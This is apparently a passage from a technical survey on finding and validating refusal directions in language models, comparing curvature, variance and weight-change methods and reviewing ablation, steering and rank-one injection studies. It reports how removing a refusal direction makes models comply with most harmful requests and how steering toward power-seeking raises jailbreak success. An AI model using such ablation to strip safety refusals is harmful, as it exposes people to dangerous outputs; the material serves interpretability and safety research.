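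Suppose the weight change from the earlier example, with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), is in a layer whose input is always (10, 1). The leading singular term, with a singular value of 3, writes to the output direction (1, 0). But the output shifts by (3, 10), which has a cosine of only 0.29 with that direction, because the smaller singular term acts on the larger input component and so has the larger effect. Comparing (1, 0) with a refusal direction would test whether the weights changed most along that direction, while comparing (3, 10) with it would test whether the activations moved along it.

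To ask which part of the weight change affects the predictions most, one can weight it by both factors of the K-FAC approximation before decomposing it:

$$B^{1/2}\,\Delta W\,A^{1/2}$$

The squared singular values of this matrix add up to K-FAC's estimate of the curvature term for the whole change, which is twice the approximate KL divergence. Each singular value therefore measures an effect on the output rather than a distance in weight space. The overlap score of Springer and colleagues also weights a change by curvature, but it gives one total for each matrix, so it doesn't identify the inputs and outputs responsible. A natural next step would be to apply the weighted decomposition to an alignment update, with $A$ and $B$ computed from harmful prompts. A comparison with harmless prompts would still be needed to show that the leading terms are specific to safety.

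### Variance and curvature directions barely overlap

Azizi and colleagues compared variance and curvature as a control for their work on the steering Hessian. They ran 2,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Qwen2.5-7B and computed the top 15 principal components of the activations at layer 21. They compared these with the 15 sharpest directions of the steering Hessian at the same layer, and the cosines of the principal angles between the two sets averaged 0.077.

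Azizi and colleagues describe this value as comparable to that of two random subspaces. It is very small, though slightly above the average of about 0.055 for random 15-dimensional subspaces in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. The sharp directions they found were therefore not simply the directions of greatest variance.

The full comparison covers only one model, one layer and one task, steering towards positive sentiment. The principal components came from encyclopedia articles, while the sharp directions came from 12 sentiment prompts and a single target token. The low overlap could therefore be partly due to the different texts. Noise in the estimates would also lower it, and the sharp directions depend on the choice of target token, as the sycophancy check showed. A better experiment would calculate both subspaces from the same harmful and harmless prompts, and compare their overlap with the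 agreement between estimates from two halves of the data.

They also tested whether the difference between the subspaces matters for steering. The probability of the target token minus that of an opposing token was −0.021 after they removed the variance directions from the steering vector, and +0.006 after they removed the sharp directions instead. The signs fit their explanation, but both values are close to zero.

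Research on model compression supports the same conclusion. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the leading principal components in blocks 3 to 8 raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441 with eight components (about 95% of the variance) and to 145 with 256 components (99.9%). The low-variance directions therefore matter to the model's predictions, though this doesn't show which of them matter most.

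In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 leading principal components halfway through the network with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block's output. They overlapped by 4%. Chance would give about 3% if Salfati used the same overlap score as above. The comparison measures correlation with later activations instead of curvature, so it is related evidence but does not replicate the 0.077 result.

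Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by its sensitivity. This is similar to the K-FAC split, but K-FAC multiplies the size of the inputs by the sensitivity of the outputs, while Salfati measures both at the same activation.

Salfati found that small random changes along each of GPT-2's principal components had about the same effect on the next token, while Wang and colleagues found that the pullback metric in the same model is highly uneven. Both can be true if the principal components lie at an angle to the directions of high curvature. For example, if the curvature is 1 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), principal components along (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both have a curvature of 0.5. Measuring sensitivity only along principal components can therefore make a model look equally sensitive in every direction when it isn't.

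*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the angle between the main variance axes and the direction associated with the model's prediction. At the final layer, the angle was about 73, 82 and 81 degrees on three sets of prompts. The paper interprets this separation as keeping other computations from interfering with the choice of the next token. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would usually be even closer to perpendicular to a few fixed axes, so the angles alone don't show that training separated the two.

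### The angles depend on the coordinates

Picozzi points out that a model's behaviour doesn't determine the coordinates of its activations. Applying any invertible linear change of basis to one layer's activations and reversing it in the next computation leaves every output the same but generally changes the principal components.

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 4 and 1 and curvatures of 1 and 9. The direction of greatest variance is the first axis and the direction of highest curvature is the second, so they are orthogonal. If the model instead stores the second coordinate at 2.5 times its value and divides by 2.5 before using it, the variances become 4 and 6.25, and the curvatures become 1 and 1.44. The second axis now has both the greatest variance and the highest curvature, so the cosine between the two leading directions has gone from 0 to 1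 without any change in what the model does.

In general, if $h' = Mh$, the covariance matrix $C$ and the pullback metric $G$ become

$$C' = MCM^\top, \qquad G' = M^{-\top}GM^{-1}$$

so the eigenvectors of both matrices depend on the coordinates. The predicted change in the output does not, because the activation step and the metric change together. The eigenvalues of the product $CG$ also stay the same. In the example they are 4 and 9 before and after, which are the variances multiplied by the curvatures. This gives Salfati's product a firmer basis than variance or curvature alone, at least when both come from the same prompts.

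The value of 0.077 therefore describes Qwen only in the coordinates in which its developers trained it. Those coordinates still matter, because normalisation layers depend on ordinary lengths and the usual training algorithms depend on how the weights are scaled. Ablation also depends on the coordinates, since it removes an orthogonal projection and a change of basis alters which directions are orthogonal. But the angle alone can't show that variance and sensitivity are separate in the function the model computes.

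Coordinates also matter when comparing models. Picozzi gave ten models the same natural texts and measured how far apart each model's next-token distributions were for every pair of texts. The distance between distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Fisher–Rao distance

$$2\arccos\sum_y \sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}$$

which is zero when they are identical. Picozzi then checked whether different models ranked the pairs of texts in the same order, from most similar to least similar. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for output distances and 0.62 for ordinary distances between activations halfway through the networks. The models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and included recurrent and state-space models as well as transformers.

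Some agreement is expected because all the models learned to predict similar text. Simple word statistics explain little of it, since at least 98% of the agreement remained after controlling for the strongest predictor based on short word sequences. In a separate test, random changes of basis steadily lowered the agreement between activations but left the agreement between outputs unchanged.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.62 is a reason to compare models by how their directions affect the output rather than by raw activation distances. It doesn't show that models share a refusal direction, because Picozzi compared distances between ordinary texts. Models with different safety training could agree on those distances and still respond very differently to harmful requests.

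### Why fine-tuning and steering treat sharp directions differently

Researchers who study fine-tuning describe sharp directions as worth protecting. Springer and colleagues place alignment in the sharpest directions of the safety Fisher matrix, and *SafeAnchor* keeps training updates out of them. Azizi and colleagues instead describe sharp directions as a hindrance to steering, and remove them from the steering vector. Wang and colleagues also favour flat directions where possible.

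The practical advice from both groups is to avoid moving the model far along a sharp direction unless a large change in its output is wanted. During fine-tuning on mathematics, any change in how the model answers harmful requests is an unwanted side effect. During steering, the change in the target behaviour is intended, but most other changes are not. Both groups measure sensitivity, but for different changes and often on different prompts.

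High curvature alone can't settle the disagreement over what a sharp direction represents, because curvature also reflects changes in wording and is the same along $u$ and $-u$. If refusal rises sharply along $u$, a deliberate push along $u$ could strengthen it, while an accidental weight change along $-u$ could destroy it. The push along $u$ might also change the tone of every reply.

Avoiding sharp directions makes steering less effective when the intended behaviour depends on them. In a sycophancy test on Llama, Azizi and colleagues got the best results by removing five sharp directions from the steering vector. Removing 25 gave worse results, which they attribute to removing too much.

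The matrix $B$ applies to both kinds of change, so researchers could test both views by calculating it at the same layer, once on harmful prompts and once on harmless ones. A direction with high curvature on both sets of prompts is a poor choice for steering and risky to disturb during fine-tuning. A direction with high curvature only on harmful prompts would be worth protecting during fine-tuning and would also be a good candidate for steering refusal.

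### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the researcher wants to know and which data are available. The resource requirements in the table are for models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | How do activations differ on average between two kinds of prompt? | A few hundred labelled prompts | One forward pass per prompt | Any other average difference between the two sets |
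| Principal components of activations | Along which directions do activations vary most? | Unlabelled prompts | One forward pass per prompt, then one decomposition | High variance without any effect on behaviour |
| SVD of a weight change | Which parts of each weight matrix did training change most? | The weights before and after training, but no prompts | One decomposition per matrix | No account of input size or output sensitivity |
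| Weight Fisher matrix with K-FAC | Which weight changes would alter the predictions most? | Prompts, with replies sampled from the model | A forward and a backward pass per reply, and two stored matrices per layer | Lost pairing between inputs and error signals |
| Pullback Fisher metric | Which activation changes would alter the next token most? | One prompt at a time | A few hundred partial forward passes per prompt | Unreliable for large steps and whole replies |
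| Steering Hessian | Which changes to a steering vector affect the target token most? | A steering vector, a target token and about 12 prompts | About 40 seconds per layer on one GPU | Dependence on the chosen token and a small sample |

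## Testing whether a located direction controls the behaviour

The methods compared so far only identify candidate directions. To find out whether a candidate controls a behaviour, researchers have to change the model's activations along it and look at what the model writes. The table lists nine tests in a practical order, with refusal as the example.

| Test | Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
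| Remove the direction | The unaltered model on the same harmful requests | The model still refuses, or its replies stop making sense |
| Add the direction | Several strengths | Refusals don't rise steadily with strength |
| Repeat both with random directions | Equal length when added, similar disturbance when removed | Random directions do nearly as well |
| Measure general ability | The unaltered model's scores | Scores fall along with refusals |
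| Measure over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | The model refuses these as readily as harmful ones |
| Recompute the direction from other samples | Directions from separate sets of similar prompts | The effect depends on the sample |
| Try new kinds of prompt | A direction fitted to the new prompts | Only the newly fitted direction works |
| Try other languages | A direction fitted in each language | Only the newly fitted direction works |
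| Try a later checkpoint | A direction refitted to that checkpoint | Only the refitted direction works |

### Removal and addition

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) define what the first two tests should show. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its replies to harmless ones. They used gradient descent to search for directions with these properties, so passing the tests on the training prompts proves little. Subtraction is a more independent check because the search did not use it. On new prompts, subtracting the optimised directions weakened refusal more, on average, than subtracting the difference-of-means direction.

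Both tests depend on counting refusals correctly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares two automatic judges with human labels on 401 replies. A trained classifier agreed with the humans on 96.3% of them, and a search for stock phrases agreed on 90.0%. In a forum post about Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher reports that phrase matching counted 15 refusals in replies to 100 harmless prompts before any intervention, but none was real. Some were replies like "I can't help you with that" to a prompt that asked about a missing article. After the researcher added the refusal direction, 99 of the 100 replies were real refusals. When the researcher added it too strongly, the model just repeated the word "prohibited", which a phrase search might also count as a refusal.

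The same researcher tested whether refusal depends on a single layer. One experiment removed the most effective layer's difference of means from every layer. Another removed each layer's own difference of means, and a third did the same but skipped the most effective layer. In each experiment, the model stopped refusing 97 or 98 of 100 harmful requests. The researcher concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

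Skipping one layer is a weak test of redundancy, however. The residual stream carries its contents forward, so whatever survives at the skipped layer is removed almost immediately at the next one. We would expect a similar result even without redundant storage. Leaving a block of consecutive layers untouched would be more informative. The experiments also differed in a way that the refusal rates don't show. The average refusal score was −3.67 when the researcher removed one direction everywhere, but about −1 in the other two experiments. On the log-odds scale of Arditi and colleagues, these scores correspond to refusal probabilities of about 2% and 27%.

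### Writing the addition into the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, made the addition permanent. Their method, rank-one safety injection, takes a difference of means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and scales it to length 1, giving $\hat s$. It then changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^\top$$

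Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. The table shows four of the nine safety-trained models tested. The last column uses WildJailbreak, the set of disguised harmful requests mentioned earlier.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Successful disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |
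| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |

These are good results for a test by addition, but the vector that the edit adds varies with the input. For an input $a$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar w^\top a)$ along $\hat s$, where $\bar w^\top a$ is the average coordinate of the matrix's normal output. If that output is (3, −1, 1), the average is 1 and the edit pushes towards refusal, but if it is (−3, 1, −1), the average is −1 and the edit pushes away from refusal. The push is therefore consistent only if the average usually has the same sign.

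The main experiments don't test a random direction in place of $\hat s$. This omission matters most for plainly harmful requests, where refusals rose by no more than 1.5 points in five of the nine models. The success rate of disguised requests fell by much more, and damage to the models probably doesn't explain this, because MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points. A random edit of equal size would still be a useful control, since ablating random directions substantially changed refusal in a small Qwen model, as described earlier.

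*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes a random control for steering. Its steering directions combined ten sparse-autoencoder features associated with refusal. Random sets of ten features had much weaker effects, which didn't increase steadily with steering strength.

### When an intervention creates the signal

A direction can pass the removal, addition and random-direction tests even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in activation patching along a single direction $v$ of length 1. Patching replaces the component along $v$ for prompt B with the component for prompt A:

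$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Suppose that later layers ignore a layer's first coordinate, but raising the second makes refusal more likely. A harmful prompt gives (2, 0) and a harmless one gives (0, 0). Only the first coordinate distinguishes the prompts, and it is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant because it is the same for both prompts. Patching from the harmful prompt into the harmless one along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives (1, 1). This raises the second coordinate from 0 to 1, making refusal more likely even though that coordinate carried no information about harm.

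The same algebra applies to ablation. Removing $v$ from the harmful activation (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which makes refusal less likely. But removing either coordinate alone does not affect refusal, because later layers do not use the first and the second is already 0. Researchers can therefore check for the problem by splitting a direction into the part that later layers use and the part they do not, then removing each separately.

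Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a task that requires a model to track names. A direction inside one MLP appeared to encode a name's position, although earlier research had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task. The hidden layer of an MLP often has about four times as many dimensions as the residual stream it writes to, so at least three quarters of those dimensions can't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to this illusion, and they found one there that faithfully represented the name's position.

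Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the definition, so using it as a test can reject good explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the work with moving the field forward.

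The objection is about which cases count as illusions and doesn't affect the algebra in the example. The risk for refusal depends partly on how researchers found the direction. The difference of means in the example is (2, 0). Ablating it has no effect on refusal, so this direction correctly fails the removal test. A search that rewards only the effect on refusal could instead find (1, 1). The optimised directions of Wollschläger and colleagues are therefore more prone to this problem than a difference of means, although working in the residual stream reduces the risk.

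### General ability and over-refusal

TruthfulQA is the benchmark most likely to reveal side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the difference of means lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points in seven models, while ablating their optimised directions lowered them by only 1.8 to 4.4 points. Part of the larger drop therefore came from the choice of direction and wasn't necessary for changing refusal. Rank-one safety injection raised TruthfulQA scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all nine safety-trained models. Since ablation lowered scores and injection raised them, general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. The directions may also affect how cautious a model is about doubtful claims.

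Over-refusal tests need harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as those in XSTest. Abu Shairah and colleagues used ordinary instructions, which a model can answer even if it has become much too cautious. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, for a given level of over-refusal on XSTest, their optimised directions produced more refusals of harmful requests than the difference of means did.

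### Steering one behaviour and weakening another

Side effects also matter for directions that aren't meant to affect refusal. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, in plain form and under six kinds of attack. They also tried removing a direction from the steering vector before using it. The table shows the average success rates.

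| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some cases were much worse than the averages. In Llama, the highest success rate for any combination of behaviour and attack was 4.7% without steering and 51.2% with it. Removing the learned direction reduced the rate with steering to 8.3%.

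Li and Kasneci trained the learned direction to preserve refusal while limiting changes to the steering effect and to refusals of harmless requests. The edited vectors kept 88 to 113% of the original steering effect on average, depending on the model, and raised refusals on XSTest by at most 4.2 points over the original vectors. In one test on Llama, however, training without either limit raised false refusals by 50 points.

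Li and Kasneci conclude that the original vectors contain a separable component that weakens safety. Their experiments show that editing the vectors can restore safety, but removing a direction from a vector can also add a component that the vector didn't have before. For example, removing the learned direction (0.6, 0.8) from the steering vector (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48), which changes the second coordinate from zero to a negative value. If lowering that coordinate promotes refusal, the edit has added a push towards refusal.

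In Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate fell below the unsteered level both when Li and Kasneci added the edited vector and when they subtracted it. If adding the vector simply pushed the model towards refusal, subtracting it would have raised the success rate, so such a push can't be the whole explanation either. Perhaps some attacks fail whenever steering disturbs the model. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this.

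Some evidence suggests that the learned vectors for the three behaviours share a component that contributes to the increase in successful harmful requests. Their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the increase in successful harmful requests fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points.

### Different kinds of refusal

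*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* applies the removal and addition tests to directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Even so, adding any one of them at the highest strength made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer.

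Directions are hard to tell apart when each makes the model refuse almost everything. At about a third of the strength that causes this, the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 38 to 82% of harmless prompts. Across strengths, though, the directions showed a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, so they may act like one control with different sensitivities. In Qwen-7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests had no clear effect.

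Ablating a direction taken from safety refusals revealed larger differences. In Gemma, 34 to 45% of non-safety refusals remained, depending on the kind of request, compared with 0 to 15% of safety refusals. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the test used prompts that Gemma had refused.

In the study's detailed results, directions mixed evenly from all 11 kinds ended an average of only 27 to 46% of refusals. The main results report 70 to 87% for one such direction, but in the detailed results those figures belong to other selections of prompts. The evidence for a large shared component is therefore weaker than the main results suggest.

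### Why orthogonal directions can interact

A model can have two orthogonal refusal directions without having two independent mechanisms, because a later layer can use the component along one direction to change the component along the other. Suppose an activation has components $(a, b)$ along the two directions, and the next layer adds $a$ to the second component whenever $a$ is positive. The layer then changes (3, 1) to (3, 4). Ablating the first direction before that layer gives (0, 1), which the layer leaves unchanged. Ablating the first direction therefore cuts the later component along the second by three quarters, from 4 to 1.

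Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions meet it if intervening on either one doesn't change the model's representation of the other, including in later layers. They report finding several refusal directions that meet this criterion.

Researchers have also found refusal cones. A cone contains every nonzero vector made by adding together a set of directions with weights that are zero or positive. The cone built from (1, 0) and (0, 1) includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), where the negative weight could make the effects of the two directions oppose each other. If every direction in a cone controls refusal, a successful test of one direction doesn't show that it is the only one that does.

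### Other samples and other prompts

A refusal direction can be very stable across samples. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions in Gemma from 100 random samples, each with 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a direction computed from about 20,000 examples. Using up to 128 prompts per class instead of 32 changed the steering results by at most four percentage points.

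The effect of ablation was much less stable. In Qwen-7B, five random draws from a mixed set of prompts gave directions whose removal ended between 17% and 64% of refusals. In Gemma, two sets of 32 harmful prompts from the same dataset, filtered differently, gave directions whose removal ended 2% and 76% of refusals. Researchers should therefore compare the angles and also repeat the intervention with each resampled direction.

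An edit that works on one set of prompts can work much less well on another. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied their method to Dolphin models, which developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. The edited Dolphin version of Llama 3.1 8B refused every prompt in a set of plainly harmful requests, but attacks from HarmBench still succeeded 47% of the time, down from 55% before the edit.

### Other languages

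Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages, giving 572 harmful test requests in each language. The requests had the same content in every language, so the researchers could separate the effect of language from that of topic. Ablating a direction extracted from English sharply increased compliance in every language. Ablating directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance across languages, to around 90% or more in nearly all cases.

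Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B also worked across languages, reducing harmful compliance to zero in most of them. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the direction isn't tied to English words, though random directions would have been a useful control.

Yoruba was the main exception. Without intervention, the three models in the main comparison complied with 57 to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4 to 10% in English. In Gemma, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance from 58% to 28%. The direction therefore affects refusal in Yoruba, although Wang and colleagues say that refusal is hard to add or remove in a language without safety alignment. Refusal in Yoruba may be weak because harmful requests often fail to activate the direction.

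Wang and colleagues attribute weaker refusal outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when points are closer to their own cluster than to the other. Scores were 0.31 to 0.50 for English and 0.20 to 0.32 for four other languages. But the score doesn't track refusal well. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), even though the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

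### A later checkpoint

Abu Shairah and colleagues extracted new directions from the Dolphin models after fine-tuning, so their experiments do not quite test whether a direction persists through further training. They instructed the models to refuse harmful requests during extraction, then removed the instruction for testing. Injecting these directions raised the refusal rate from 50% to 86% in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 64% to 92% in a 24-billion-parameter model. Directions extracted without the instruction made three of the four models refuse less.

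These results show that a refitted direction can restore refusal, but they don't show that the original direction still works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites an earlier finding that refusal directions from chat models also work in their base models, which is transfer to an earlier checkpoint. Transfer to a later checkpoint needs a separate test because fine-tuning can rotate the directions that matter, as *SafeAnchor* found for Fisher directions.

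### Applying the tests to an invented example

Suppose researchers compute a difference-of-means direction from a chat model's residual stream and get the following results on new prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, direction removed | 96% | 12% | 90–97% with 99 random directions |
| Ordinary requests refused, direction added | 1% | 93% | 0–3% with 99 random directions |
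| General knowledge score, direction removed | 68% | 68% | 67–68% with random directions |
| TruthfulQA score, direction removed | 55% | 50% | 54–56% with random directions |
| Disguised harmful requests refused, direction added gently | 60% | 82% | 58–63% with random directions |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous refused, direction added gently | 8% | 35% | 7–10% with random directions |
| Harmful requests refused, resampled directions removed | 96% | 9–21% | Ten separate samples |
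| Unanswerable questions declined, direction removed | 80% | 74% | 15% with a direction fitted to them |
| Harmful requests in Thai refused, direction removed | 90% | 20% | 14% with a Thai direction |
| Harmful requests refused after fine-tuning, original direction removed | 88% | 61% | 10% with a refitted direction |

The researchers can conclude that, in the original checkpoint, refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on this direction and that adding it is enough to cause refusals. Random directions don't explain either effect, and the effect of removing the direction isn't specific to one sample of prompts. The interventions are also unlikely to work by activating a dormant pathway, because the direction is a difference of means in the residual stream. Refusal depends on the direction in Thai too, but one additional language isn't enough to call the direction universal.

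The results don't justify calling the direction tested on harmful requests "the refusal direction". Removing it barely changes how the model handles unanswerable questions, while a direction fitted to those questions has a large effect. Other directions might also control refusal of harmful requests equally well.

Removing the direction lowers the TruthfulQA score more than removing random directions does, so the direction is not specific to refusal. It would also make a poor safeguard at the low strength tested, because refusals of disguised harmful requests rise by 22 points while mistaken refusals of harmless requests rise by 27.

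After fine-tuning, removing the original direction stops some refusals, but most remain. Removing a refitted direction stops nearly all of them. The original direction therefore no longer captures most of what controls refusal, and a monitor that relies on it would need refitting.
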